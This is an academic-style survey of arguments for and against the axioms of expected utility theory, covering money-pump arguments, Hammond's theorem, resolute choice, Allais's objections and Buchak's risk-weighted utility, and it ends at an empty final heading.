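The normative claim concerns how an agent should choose, so a rival theory that predicts choices better does not refute it. Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, compared this "should" to the sense in which a builder should multiply a room's length by its width, rather than add them, to get the floor area. ("Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility.) He wrote that people often break such rules, but that they are not acting reasonably when they do. He considered the discussion of these norms a problem in logic, not psychology, and ended by pointing out that he had never claimed people behave reasonably.

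Nobody can check the independence axiom the way a builder can check the rule for floor area, by covering the floor with square tiles and counting them. Its defenders therefore have to support it by other means.

### The appeal of the axioms themselves

Under Marschak's version of independence, if you like P exactly as much as Q, you should like a gamble between P and R exactly as much as a gamble between Q and R at the same odds. In 1950 he showed that this postulate, together with some milder ones, implies maximizing expected utility, and in 1951 he proved the converse. Anyone who accepts the milder postulates and finds this one more obviously right than the expected utility rule therefore has a reason to accept the rule.

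Marschak defended the postulate by distinguishing gambles from bundles of goods, as with the raffles. Owning a car may make a country house more attractive than a city house, but if you can win the car only instead of a house, it gives you no reason to prefer one house to the other.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) starts from an even simpler case. A coin toss will send you to either Freedonia or Sylvania, and someone offers to add spending money to the Freedonia trip. The gamble with the added money is surely better, since you lose nothing if the coin sends you to Sylvania.

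This example supports less than the full axiom. The spending money improves one possible outcome and leaves the other unchanged. Even critics of independence, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, agree that this makes a gamble better. But independence also applies when the replacement is itself a gamble. Suppose you would rather have a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million than $1 million for certain. Independence then implies that you should also want to make that trade on an 11 percent branch of a larger lottery, even if every other branch pays $1 million and the trade creates the only chance of ending up with nothing. A person can find the travel example obvious and still hesitate to make this trade.

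Appealing directly to independence therefore does little to persuade someone who has thought about the axiom and still prefers A in Allais's first problem and D in his second. A defender can insist that maximizing expected utility is part of what it is to take effective means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this answer, then gives other arguments for readers who find it unsatisfying. To persuade those readers, a defender has to start from something they already accept.

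### Success in the long run

Most people accept that a good policy should pay off in the long run. Suppose one option gives you 1 unit of utility for certain, and another gives you an even chance of 3 units or nothing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If you take the gamble once, you have a 50 percent chance of doing worse than with the certain unit. If you take it ten times, your chance of getting less than 10 units is about 17 percent, and if you take it a hundred times, your chance of getting less than 100 units is below a tenth of 1 percent. By the law of large numbers, your average per round almost certainly approaches the expected utility as the number of independent rounds grows.

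Marschak tried to turn this into a general argument. He treated a strategy as a set of rules for responding to whatever situations come up, year after year. Under his "rule of long run success", one strategy ranks above another if the probability that it does at least as well approaches 1 as the number of years grows. He found this rule more convincing than the expected utility rule. If maximizing expected utility always satisfied it, everyone who cares about the long run would have a reason to do so.

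Marschak could prove this only by assuming that the variance of utility shrinks to zero as the period gets longer, which makes the utility of a long enough history almost certain in advance. He called the assumption "hardly plausible" and conceded that the argument might not work under any plausible conditions.

Suppose a person whose utility equals their wealth can bet everything they own each year, with a 60 percent chance of doubling it and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet raises their expected wealth by 20 percent, so they always bet. After ten years, they have a 0.6 percent chance of being 1,024 times richer and a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing. They satisfy all four VNM axioms, but someone who never bets will almost certainly end up richer, and the probability of this approaches 1 as the years pass. The law of large numbers doesn't help the gambler because it applies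 to sums of results, and each of these bets multiplies the result of the last.

Even where results add up, the long-run argument does not cover choices that people make only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives choosing a career, a spouse and a place to live as examples. Marschak's own first example of the expected utility rule was Pascal's wager on immortality, which nobody can repeat. Someone who takes B in Allais's first problem and wins nothing can't expect another offer of a million dollars to make up for it.

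The encyclopedia raises two further problems. The rounds have to be independent, but a patient who stays sick after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay sick after the next. The law also makes average luck only highly probable, so a long run of bad luck remains possible.

A defender could answer that a life contains many risky choices, and that luck tends to even out across them even when no two are alike. That is a good reason not to worry much about small risks, but it depends on no single choice mattering much more than the rest. An agent could maximize expected utility over all the small gambles in life, make the Allais choices when millions are at stake, and still do as well in the long run as the argument requires.

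### A money pump against cyclic preferences

Arguments from exploitation avoid this limitation because one encounter with an exploiter is enough. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four axioms this way. He begins with an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey.

A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because the $1,000 difference is too large to give up for prestige.

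The dean asks for $20 to change A into C, and the candidate pays. The dean then asks for $20 to change C into B, and another $20 to change B into A. The candidate pays both times and now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who thinks ahead can avoid this. Suppose they know that the dean will make exactly these three offers. They can predict that if they accept the second offer and get B, they will then pay to exchange it for A, and will have paid $60 in total. If they refuse the second offer, they keep C and have paid only $20. They prefer C, so they accept the first offer, which is an exchange they wanted, and refuse the second.

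Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a different series of offers that works on people who think ahead. The candidate again starts with A, and the dean announces the whole procedure in advance:

1. The candidate can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the meeting.
2. A candidate who doesn't pay can swap A for B, which also ends the meeting.
3. A candidate who refuses B can either swap A for C or keep A, at no charge.

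At the third step the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. Refusing B at the second step would therefore lead to C, so they would take B, which they prefer to C. This means that refusing to pay at the first step would lead to B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, so they pay. But if they had refused all three offers, they would have kept A for free.

Some philosophers distrust this kind of backward reasoning. The candidate predicts that they would choose rationally at the third step, but perhaps only someone who had already chosen irrationally would get that far. Gustafsson replies that this pump does not depend on how people behave after a mistake. If someone could reach the third step without making a mistake, they would choose C there, so refusing B would have been a mistake, which is a contradiction. Likewise, if someone could reach the second step without a mistake,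 they would take B there, so refusing to pay would have been a mistake. Paying at once is therefore the only rational choice.

Gustafsson blames the candidate's preferences rather than the decision to pay, because those preferences make it sensible to pay for something that was free.

Critics have also objected that if money pumps show irrationality, then even preferring more money to less is irrational. In their example, an agent gets an endless series of offers, each adding to their money, but must return everything and pay a penalty if they accept them all. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept them all, since accepting the first would then lead to the penalty. Still, wherever the agent stops, they pass up money they could have had. Defenders of money pumps therefore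 can't treat passing up a sure gain as proof of irrationality. They have to rely on the narrower principle that a rational agent who knows what offers are coming never pays for something they could keep for free.

The argument from the dean's offers rules out only cycles of strict preference. Gustafsson gives further arguments for the rest of transitivity, for completeness and for continuity, though he concedes that the argument for continuity is not quite a money pump.

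### The sequential argument for independence

A similar argument applies to the Allais choices if we divide the first problem into two stages. With probability 89 percent, you get $1 million whether you chose A or B. In the remaining 11 percent of cases, A pays $1 million, and B gives you a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Multiplying 11 percent by 10/11 gives the 10 percent chance of $5 million in Allais's version.

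Suppose you prefer A to B, but would take the gamble over $1 million if those were your only options. You start with B and pay $1,000 to swap it for A. If the 11 percent branch comes up, you face that same choice, so you pay another $1,000 to swap back to the gamble.

| Branch | If you had kept B | After your swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 89 percent | $1 million | $1 million, less $1,000 |
| 11 percent | the gamble | the gamble, less $2,000 |

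You are worse off in both cases than if you had refused to trade.

You may instead prefer $1 million to the gamble when those are the only options. Your preference for A then causes no trouble, but your preference for D in Allais's second problem does. In that problem, the 89 percent branch pays nothing, and the 11 percent branch pays $1 million under C and the gamble under D. You start with C and pay $1,000 to swap it for D. If the 11 percent branch comes up, you pay another $1,000 to swap the gamble for $1 million. Compared with keeping C, you are $1,000 poorer on the 89 percent branch and $2,000 poorer on the 11 percent branch.

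Foresight prevents these double swaps too. If you know that you will swap back, you can see that paying for A only gets you B with less money. But the exploiter can also start when you hold A, the sure million. You know that if the 11 percent branch comes up, you will be free to exchange your million for the gamble, and that you will do so. The exploiter offers to withdraw that option now for $1,000. Refusing to pay amounts to choosing B, and you prefer A to B even at a cost of $1,000, so you pay. If you had refused both offers, you would have kept the full million. Someone with the opposite preference on the branch can fall into the same trap starting from D, by paying to stop themselves from later exchanging the gamble for $1 million.

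Gustafsson covers the remaining people, those exactly indifferent between $1 million and the gamble, with an argument that uses only the two Allais choices. A coin toss decides which problem you face, and you start with C if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, you can pay $1,000 to swap C for D, or B for A. If you have the Allais preferences, you pay either way. But before the toss, keeping and swapping both give a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, so you pay $1,000 without changing your chances. If you foresee this, the exploiter can charge you $500 before the toss to cancel the later offers, although you could have refused every offer for free.

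Gustafsson sets out the assumptions behind this last version:

- If you prefer one option to another, you would still prefer it after paying some small amount.
- If two packages give the same chances of the same prizes, but one of them always comes with less money, you prefer the other.
- You take into account what you would choose later, at least at points you could reach without choosing irrationally.
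- Only what can still happen from a given point affects what it is rational to choose there, which is separability.
- A rational agent who knows what offers are coming does not pay for something they could keep for free.
- Somebody could actually face this series of offers.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

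The argument also relies on the VNM theorem's assumption about two-stage lotteries, which matters because the Allais pattern is less common when the options come in two stages. A person who prefers A to B as single draws, but loses that preference when the exploiter presents them in two stages, would escape the pump but violate the assumption about stages.

Ruling out the Allais choices does not establish the whole independence axiom. To show this, Gustafsson invented a theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. A gamble's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. An agent who follows the theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent once each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, because both mixtures have value zero. This violates independence without producing the Allais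 pattern. To exclude such theories, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness, transitivity and the principle from the travel example that improving one possible outcome and leaving the rest alone always makes a gamble better.

### Hammond's result

The economist Peter Hammond argued for independence without appealing to an exploiter. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he studied decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events. In the terms many later writers use, he showed that dynamic consistency and separability together imply independence. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, they carry out the plan they judged best at the start.

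For the core of the proof, suppose you prefer p to q. Consider a tree in which, with probability λ, you choose between p and q, and otherwise you receive r. If you reach the choice, r can no longer happen, so by separability you ignore it and choose p. By dynamic consistency, choosing p must have been the plan you judged best at the start. You therefore preferred λp + (1 − λ)r to λq + (1 − λ)r, as independence requires.

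Hammond's own premises are worded differently. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, lists them in a plain-language summary that Hammond endorsed. The agent follows a rule that marks options as acceptable or not at every choice point, and the result needs four assumptions about it:

- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behavior leads to the same consequences in both. Anything that ought to affect a decision, such as regret, has to count as part of a consequence.
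- At each choice point, the agent treats the rest of the tree as a new problem.
- The rule covers every possible finite tree with the given consequences.
- The rule always marks at least one option as acceptable.

The assumption about consequences requires dynamic consistency, meaning that choosing step by step must lead to the same consequences as choosing a whole plan at once. The assumption about the rest of the tree is separability. An agent's behavior meets all four conditions exactly when it fits a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a restricted sure-thing principle. To get expected utility, Hammond adds that acceptable choices vary continuously with the probabilities. When the probabilities are not given, he also assumes that the state of the world affects a choice only if it affects what the agent receives.

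Hammond's theorem gets completeness rather easily, as Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out in a comment on Grilo's summary. It treats two options as tied whenever a rule accepts both, though the rule may reflect an inability to compare them rather than indifference.

### Two ways out

Anyone who thinks a rational agent may violate independence has to reject one of the theorem's premises, since the theorem is valid. A recent forum essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, argues that agents can violate independence and still avoid exploitation, and describes two kinds of agent that reject different premises.

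Sophisticated choosers give up dynamic consistency. They predict what they will want at each later point and choose the best plan they can expect to carry out, even if they would prefer a different one. The essay concludes that money pumps can't exploit them. This is true of the double swap, but not when an exploiter charges $1,000 to withdraw a later offer. Sophisticated choosers pay because they foresee what they would do if the offer stood.

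Buchak and others have replied that keeping the full million was never an option for such a person, because they had no way to make their later self refuse the gamble. Paying $1,000 was the best they could do. Gustafsson accepts that the payment was reasonable but says that the person's own preferences created the problem. This seems a good answer, because neither a change in preferences nor a lack of information explains why the person had to pay to stop their later self from gambling.

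The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the alternative, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one and sticks to it. If they hold the sure million, they plan to refuse the gamble and do refuse it when the 11 percent branch comes up, so they don't need to pay anyone to withdraw the offer. They give up separability, because their refusal depends on a branch that can no longer happen. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome but was worth making.

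Gustafsson argues that if the resolute agent still prefers the gamble when refusing it, they are choosing what they like less. He considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything the agent cares about. McClennen's defenders can say that adopting the plan served the agent's ends better than not adopting it. Gustafsson answers that an agent on the 11 percent branch is no longer choosing whether to adopt a plan, and could drop the plan now and get something they prefer.

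Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that they no longer want the gamble. Refusing is then rational, but the agent has escaped only by abandoning the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. Gustafsson counts this escape as "a victory for money-pump arguments". Or perhaps the plan makes the agent unable to take the gamble, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that being able to bind yourself is an extra option, which the original problem did not include. An exploiter could also make this option so expensive that the agent would rather not use it.

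Resolute choosers can better defend themselves by saying that they care about keeping to their plans, or about not being exploited. On this view, getting $1 million and keeping to the plan is a different outcome from merely getting $1 million, and the agent prefers it to getting the gamble and breaking the plan. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because the agent made the plan for reasons that no longer apply, and an opportunity already lost is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad meal.

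This reply commits Gustafsson to more than the axioms, which don't restrict what an agent may want. He has to add that some wants are irrational in themselves, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Anyone who sees nothing irrational in valuing steadfastness can reject this addition, but whether they still violate independence then depends on how we describe the outcomes.

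*On The Independence Axiom* offers a different kind of resolute agent, one who maximizes the long-run growth rate of their wealth, as the physicist Ole Peters recommends. This is a poor example. When gains and losses multiply, maximizing growth amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, as the essay notes. In that setting the agent has an ordinary utility function and satisfies independence, so they want to carry out their plan at every step and need no special resolve to do it.

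The dispute is now mainly about separability. Independence requires you to ignore a shared branch that may still happen, whereas separability requires you to ignore only branches that can no longer happen. Someone who doubts independence may well accept separability, and the sequential argument then gives them a real reason to give up the Allais choices. Other people make those choices because they care about the safety of the plan as a whole, and they may see no reason to stop caring halfway through. To them, accepting separability means assuming most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Gustafsson's replies show that these people need to explain why the plan still matters on the 11 percent branch. He has not shown that they can't explain it, unless we also accept his view of what it is rational to care about.

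The two sides disagree about premises, each of which is a claim about what rationality requires or permits. Evidence about behavior plays only a minor role. Researchers have found, for example, that people do not let others pump money out of them indefinitely. This does not trouble Gustafsson, because someone who changes their preferences to stop the losses has learned the intended lesson. He would worry more if otherwise rational people went on paying. But that would be an objection only if we had already judged those people to be otherwise rational, and we could not establish that by counting them. Similarly, a survey could measure how many people disregard branches that can no longer happen, but it would still take an argument to show that a rational agent must disregard them.

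## The view that an ideal agent may break an axiom

Anyone who says that a rational agent may break an axiom has to describe an agent who makes no mistakes and still has good reason to break it. One possible agent of this kind is enough to show that rationality doesn't require the axiom.

### Allais's shorter list

Allais presented his two problems as an argument about an ideal agent. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, traces the argument to a 1952 conference in Paris, where Allais debated Savage and the American economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson defended expected utility as a norm. Allais welcomed this and replied that the whole problem was whether a rational man should follow it.

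Allais thought that consistency requires only three things of an agent:

- The agent can put all the options in order, from best to worst.
- The agent uses objective probabilities when they are available.
- The agent's preferences respect stochastic dominance, so a lottery with better chances all round always ranks higher.

The first condition covers completeness and transitivity, and the third is weaker than independence. An agent who ranks Allais's four options A, B, D, C, from best to worst, makes the Allais choices and can still meet all three conditions, since no option dominates one ranked above it.

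Defenders of independence could object that Allais had merely stipulated a shorter list than theirs. Mongin suspects that Allais also appealed to the choices of people generally agreed to be rational because he expected this objection. But Allais had reasons for leaving independence out. In *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he objected that maximizing expected utility ignores how psychological values are spread around their average. He thought that people who choose A show a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty".

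This objection depends on what utility is. Allais believed that how much a person values each prize is a psychological fact, which we could measure without asking about gambles. If he was right, we can ask whether an agent should care about the spread of those values as well as their average. VNM utilities come from choices between gambles, so they already reflect whatever attitude to risk the agent has. But they exist only for agents who satisfy the axioms, so a defender can't use them to show that everyone should.

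Allais also denied that we can judge the chances in a lottery one at a time. Lottery A combines 11 chances in 100 of winning $1 million with 89 more chances of the same prize, while lottery C combines them with 89 chances of winning nothing. He thought the 11 chances could matter differently in the two lotteries. Marschak had argued that the prizes in a lottery cannot complement each other as a car and a country house do, because you never get both. Allais could answer that you have all the chances together until the draw.

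Mongin points out that consistency neither requires nor forbids such concerns, just as it does not determine the shape of a person's utility curve. These concerns therefore support only the conclusion that the Allais choices are not irrational, but that is enough to reject independence as a requirement of rationality.

Allais still needed a rule for how much security should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed scoring a gamble by its expected utility plus an adjustment for the standard deviation and skewness of its utilities. Rules of this kind can violate his own third condition. Suppose a free ticket has a 1 percent chance of giving 100 units of utility and otherwise gives nothing. Its average is 1 and its standard deviation is about 10. An agent who subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation scores the ticket at about −1, and so prefers no ticket, which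 scores 0, even though the ticket could not leave them worse off.

### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* begins with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat both as valuing each extra dollar less than the one before. Buchak wants to describe Bob's attitude to risk separately from how much he values money.

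To score a gamble, list its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², an agent who values every dollar equally thinks a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25, because the possible gain gets a weight of (1/2)² = 1/4.

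With this second function, and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, Allais's options score as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B and D.

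Buchak shows that the Allais choices are possible only if raising the chance of winning from 99 to 100 percent adds more weight than raising it from 10 to 11 percent. Here the first increase adds 0.0199 and the second 0.0021, so the percentage point that makes winning certain counts more than nine times as much. If $1 million has a utility of 1, the agent makes the Allais choices for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99. As long as r always increases, a better chance of a good outcome always improves the score, so the agent respects stochastic dominance.

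Buchak also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose you would refuse a coin toss in which you lose $100 or win $110, however much money you have. If you maximize expected utility, and extra money never becomes more valuable as you get richer, you must also refuse a toss in which you lose $1,000 or win any sum at all. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth means that an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value with every $210 you gain. At that rate, the value to you of any gain stays below a fixed limit, however large the gain is.

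A risk-weighted agent with r(P) = P² who values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, but accepts the larger one once the prize exceeds $3,000. Nobody seems to be as cautious about large prizes as Rabin's result requires, which is strong evidence that expected utility misdescribes people. It is weaker evidence against expected utility as a standard for rational agents, because a defender can say that people make their mistake when they turn down the small bets.

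### Why the formula needs its own defense

Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the formula is formally identical to one the economist John Quiggin had already published in 1982 to describe how people choose. Tversky and Kahneman used nearly the same formula in the 1992 version of prospect theory, but treated gains and losses separately.

How well the expected utility formula fits people's choices does not settle whether it is a standard for rational ones. The reversals that Honda and Sun found suggest that people choose in some other way, but the formula could still be correct as a norm. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, classes Buchak's argument as normative. Buchak agrees that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences but denies that it is necessary.

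To choose good means to their ends, an agent has to judge how much they value each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it. Buchak defends the formula by arguing that these two judgments do not settle what to do. Two people may value money equally and agree on all the odds, yet one thinks the best way to pursue money is to secure a moderate amount, and the other thinks it is to try for a large one. Under expected utility theory, rationality requires everyone to go by the average. Buchak thinks agents may decide for themselves whether to do so, as they may decide what to value.

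She uses coin tosses to show exactly where such an agent departs from expected utility:

| First option | Second option | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads, $150 on tails | $0 on heads, $170 on tails | indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $150 on tails | $100 on heads, $170 on tails | indifferent |
| $10 on heads, $50 on tails | $0 on heads, $70 on tails | indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $50 on tails | $100 on heads, $70 on tails | prefers the second |

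In every row, the first option pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. For an expected utility maximizer, the first two rows imply that going from $0 to $10 adds as much utility as going from $100 to $110. The third row implies that going from $0 to $10 also adds as much as going from $50 to $70. The agent should therefore be indifferent in the last row as well.

A risk-weighted agent can have all four preferences. Suppose the agent values every dollar equally and gives the better side of the coin a weight of one third, so the worse side counts twice as much. In the first three rows, heads is the worse side, so an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. In the last row, tails is the worse side, so the same exchange is a bad one. Buchak compares this to thinking it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round.

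Buchak requires the agent's probabilities to stay fixed, so the agent is not a pessimist who thinks tails becomes more likely when it pays badly. The agent knows the coin is fair and still gives more importance to the worse outcome.

### Objections to risk weighting

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. If so, Buchak's objection applies to the usual way of describing outcomes and not to the axioms. Pettigrew also thinks that the agents Buchak describes are bad at estimating what their options are worth.

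Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this second argument with a fair coin. You can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet is worth 100 units of utility, a losing bet is worth 0, and not betting is worth 50. An expected utility maximizer values each bet at 50, and a risk-weighted agent with r(P) = P² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the expected utility maximizer and 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 for the risk-weighted agent, whose estimates are therefore certain to be less accurate by this measure.

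Buchak replies that an option's value ranks it as a means to the agent's ends, rather than forecasting how it will turn out, and that the risk-weighted agent's actual choice, which is not to bet, is a perfectly good one. She concedes that her theory gives up the idea of an agent who tries to estimate the value of acts accurately, in the usual sense of accuracy. This is a real disadvantage, but only someone who already thinks of an option's value as a forecast should find the argument decisive.

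Risk-weighted agents may also turn down free information. Suppose the agent with r(P) = P² is offered, before choosing between A and B, the chance to learn whether the 89 percent branch, where both options pay $1 million, has come up. If it has not, the agent will prefer a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to a certain $1 million, which scores 1. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to choosing B, which scores 0.9901, while refusing it lets the agent choose A, which scores 1. So the agent refuses, and would still refuse if offered a small payment to accept. An expected utility maximizer never has a reason to avoid free information that affects only their own choice.

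The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that this agent passes up something better by their own standards, since they could accept the information and the payment and then choose the $1 million anyway. Buchak answers that an agent who can only predict their later choices, and not make them in advance, does not have this option. Such an agent is like two people who each choose sensibly but end up with a result that both like less than another. An agent who can make a plan and stick to it, which is called resolute choice, can take the information and the payment without giving up the million.

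Buchak does not decide between these pictures, but says resolute choice may be the better answer if a person's stages are more unified than separate people are. An ideal agent's stages surely are more unified, and such an agent should not have to treat tomorrow's decision like a stranger's. The best defense of risk weighting therefore seems to depend on resolute choice and on an answer to Gustafsson's objections to it.

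Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, raise a different problem. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only when outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that it then has trouble producing the Allais choices. Even someone who gets $1 million for certain still faces risks to their health and everything else they care about. Suppose that events unrelated to the prizes have a 50 percent chance of adding 10 units of utility to the agent's life. With the same utilities and weights as before, the options now score as follows:

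| Option | Without the other risk | With the other risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.50 |
| B | 0.9901 | 3.54 |
| C | 0.0121 | 2.56 |
| D | 0.02 | 2.61 |

The agent now chooses B and D, as an expected utility maximizer would. Choosing A no longer makes any outcome certain, so the last percentage point has lost most of its extra weight. The Allais choices are still possible, but only if $5 million is worth between about 1.11 and 1.27 times as much to the agent as $1 million. Before, the range was 1.21 to 2.99.

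Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answered an earlier version of this objection, but Thoma and Weisberg dispute both of her replies. If they are right, her theory does little to justify the choices that made it attractive. That would not vindicate the independence axiom, though. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, but they think her theory doesn't handle risk adequately either.

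### Options that an agent cannot rank

Allais and Buchak both keep completeness, but others find it the hardest axiom to accept. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without it in 1962, doubted it even as a standard for rational agents.

The main argument against completeness uses Savage's test of adding a small bonus to one option. Suppose you are choosing between a career in the army (A) and one in the priesthood (B), and you prefer neither. The army then raises its salary offer slightly, making that option A+, and you still have no preference between the two careers. You prefer A+ to A, so if you were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require you to prefer A+ to B. You don't, so you are not indifferent between A and B. Since you don't prefer either one, your preferences violate completeness.

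A defender could define indifference as having no preference either way. Completeness would then be true by definition, but transitivity would fail, because you would be indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet prefer A+ to A. So the definition only changes which axiom these attitudes break.

A better reply is that you do prefer one career, or find them exactly equal, but don't know which. On this view, you can handle uncertainty about your own values like any other uncertainty, by giving each possibility a probability and maximizing expected utility. Other philosophers think it is indeterminate which career you prefer, or that the two cannot be compared. Ruth Chang holds that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

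If someone lacks a preference between two options only out of ignorance, an ideal agent would not have that gap. A critic of the completeness axiom therefore needs a case in which more knowledge would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a choice between staying with one's ailing mother and joining the Free French. Someone could know what each choice would mean for everyone involved and still find that neither loyalty to their mother nor loyalty to their country outweighed the other. It is hard to say what further fact they would be missing.

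Without completeness, we can still represent preferences with numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had their own doubts about the axiom, thought a theory without it was possible but more complicated. In Aumann's approach, at least one utility function agrees with all the preferences the agent does have. We can collect every function that does so into a set and treat the set as a committee. The agent prefers one option to another only when the whole committee agrees. A committee of two might rate the careers like this:

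| Career | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Army (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Army with higher salary (A+) | 11 | 6 |
| Priesthood (B) | 5 | 10 |

Both members rate A+ above A, but they disagree about where the priesthood ranks. Each member maximizes expected utility, so an agent can have gaps of this kind in its preferences and still satisfy independence.

The committee also needs a rule for choosing when its members disagree. Aumann suggested that the agent may choose any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. A stricter rule allows only options that at least one member ranks first. Suppose you could also become an army chaplain, and both members of the committee rank this between the army and the priesthood. Aumann's rule allows you to become a chaplain, because there is no alternative that both members prefer. The stricter rule does not, because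 neither member ranks it first.

### Trading through a gap

Agents with gaps in their preferences seem open to exploitation. Suppose you hold A+, the army career with the higher salary, and someone offers you B, the priesthood, in exchange. You don't prefer either, so you may accept. They then offer you A, the army career at the ordinary salary, in exchange for B. Again you have no preference, so you may accept. You have then given up the higher salary for nothing.

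This is a weaker money pump than the dean's offers to the job candidate, because the candidate preferred each new contract to the old one, whereas you could have refused either trade without going against your preferences. You can protect yourself by refusing any option that is worse than one you have already given up. After trading A+ for B, you would refuse A. You then can't end up with something worse than what you started with, however many trades someone offers.

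The rule does make your choices depend on the past. Someone who started with the priesthood and never held A+ may accept A, but you may not, although you both face the same offer. This violates separability, as resolute choice does. However, Gustafsson's main complaint about resolute choosers was that they may have to refuse something they prefer. You aren't doing that when you keep B, because you have no preference between B and A.

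Gustafsson could still say that the lost salary is a sunk cost and should not affect what you do now. But your other reasons do not decide between B and A, and you have to choose somehow. You lose nothing by your own standards if you let your earlier trades decide. So the possibility of this trade is not a good reason to think an ideal agent must be able to rank everything.

### An outcome of infinite value

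Continuity fails if one outcome is worth more than any amount of another. A religious believer might prefer eternal life to a pleasant life on earth with nothing after it, and prefer the pleasant life to a slightly duller one. Continuity requires that the believer find some gamble between eternal life and the duller life exactly as good as the pleasant life. But if eternal life is infinitely valuable to them, any chance of it above zero makes the gamble better than the pleasant life. With no chance of it, they get the duller life, which is worse, so no probability makes them indifferent.

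We can represent this believer's preferences with two scales. The believer compares options by their chance of eternal life, and considers earthly happiness only to break ties. Giving eternal life an infinite utility instead would misrepresent the believer, because a 1 percent chance of it and a 99 percent chance would both have infinite expected utility, and the believer surely prefers the better chance. The two-scale preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

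But ties may never happen. If everything the believer does slightly changes their chance of eternal life, earthly happiness will never affect their choices. They would give up a lifetime of it to improve that chance by one in a trillion. Some philosophers avoid this result by treating very small probabilities as zero. Some believers may conclude that they do not value eternal life infinitely. But a believer who understands and accepts these consequences violates continuity without obviously making a mistake.

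An agent's attitude to risk can have the same effect even if no outcome is infinitely valuable. Easwaran extends Buchak's theory to agents who give infinite weight to a gamble's worst outcome. Such an agent refuses even the smallest chance of falling below a guaranteed minimum, whatever the possible gain. Under the older maximin rule, which compares gambles only by their worst outcomes, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is no better than one for $50 or nothing. Easwaran's agents also count the other outcomes, so they prefer the $100 toss and respect stochastic dominance.

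### What a critic of the axioms must show

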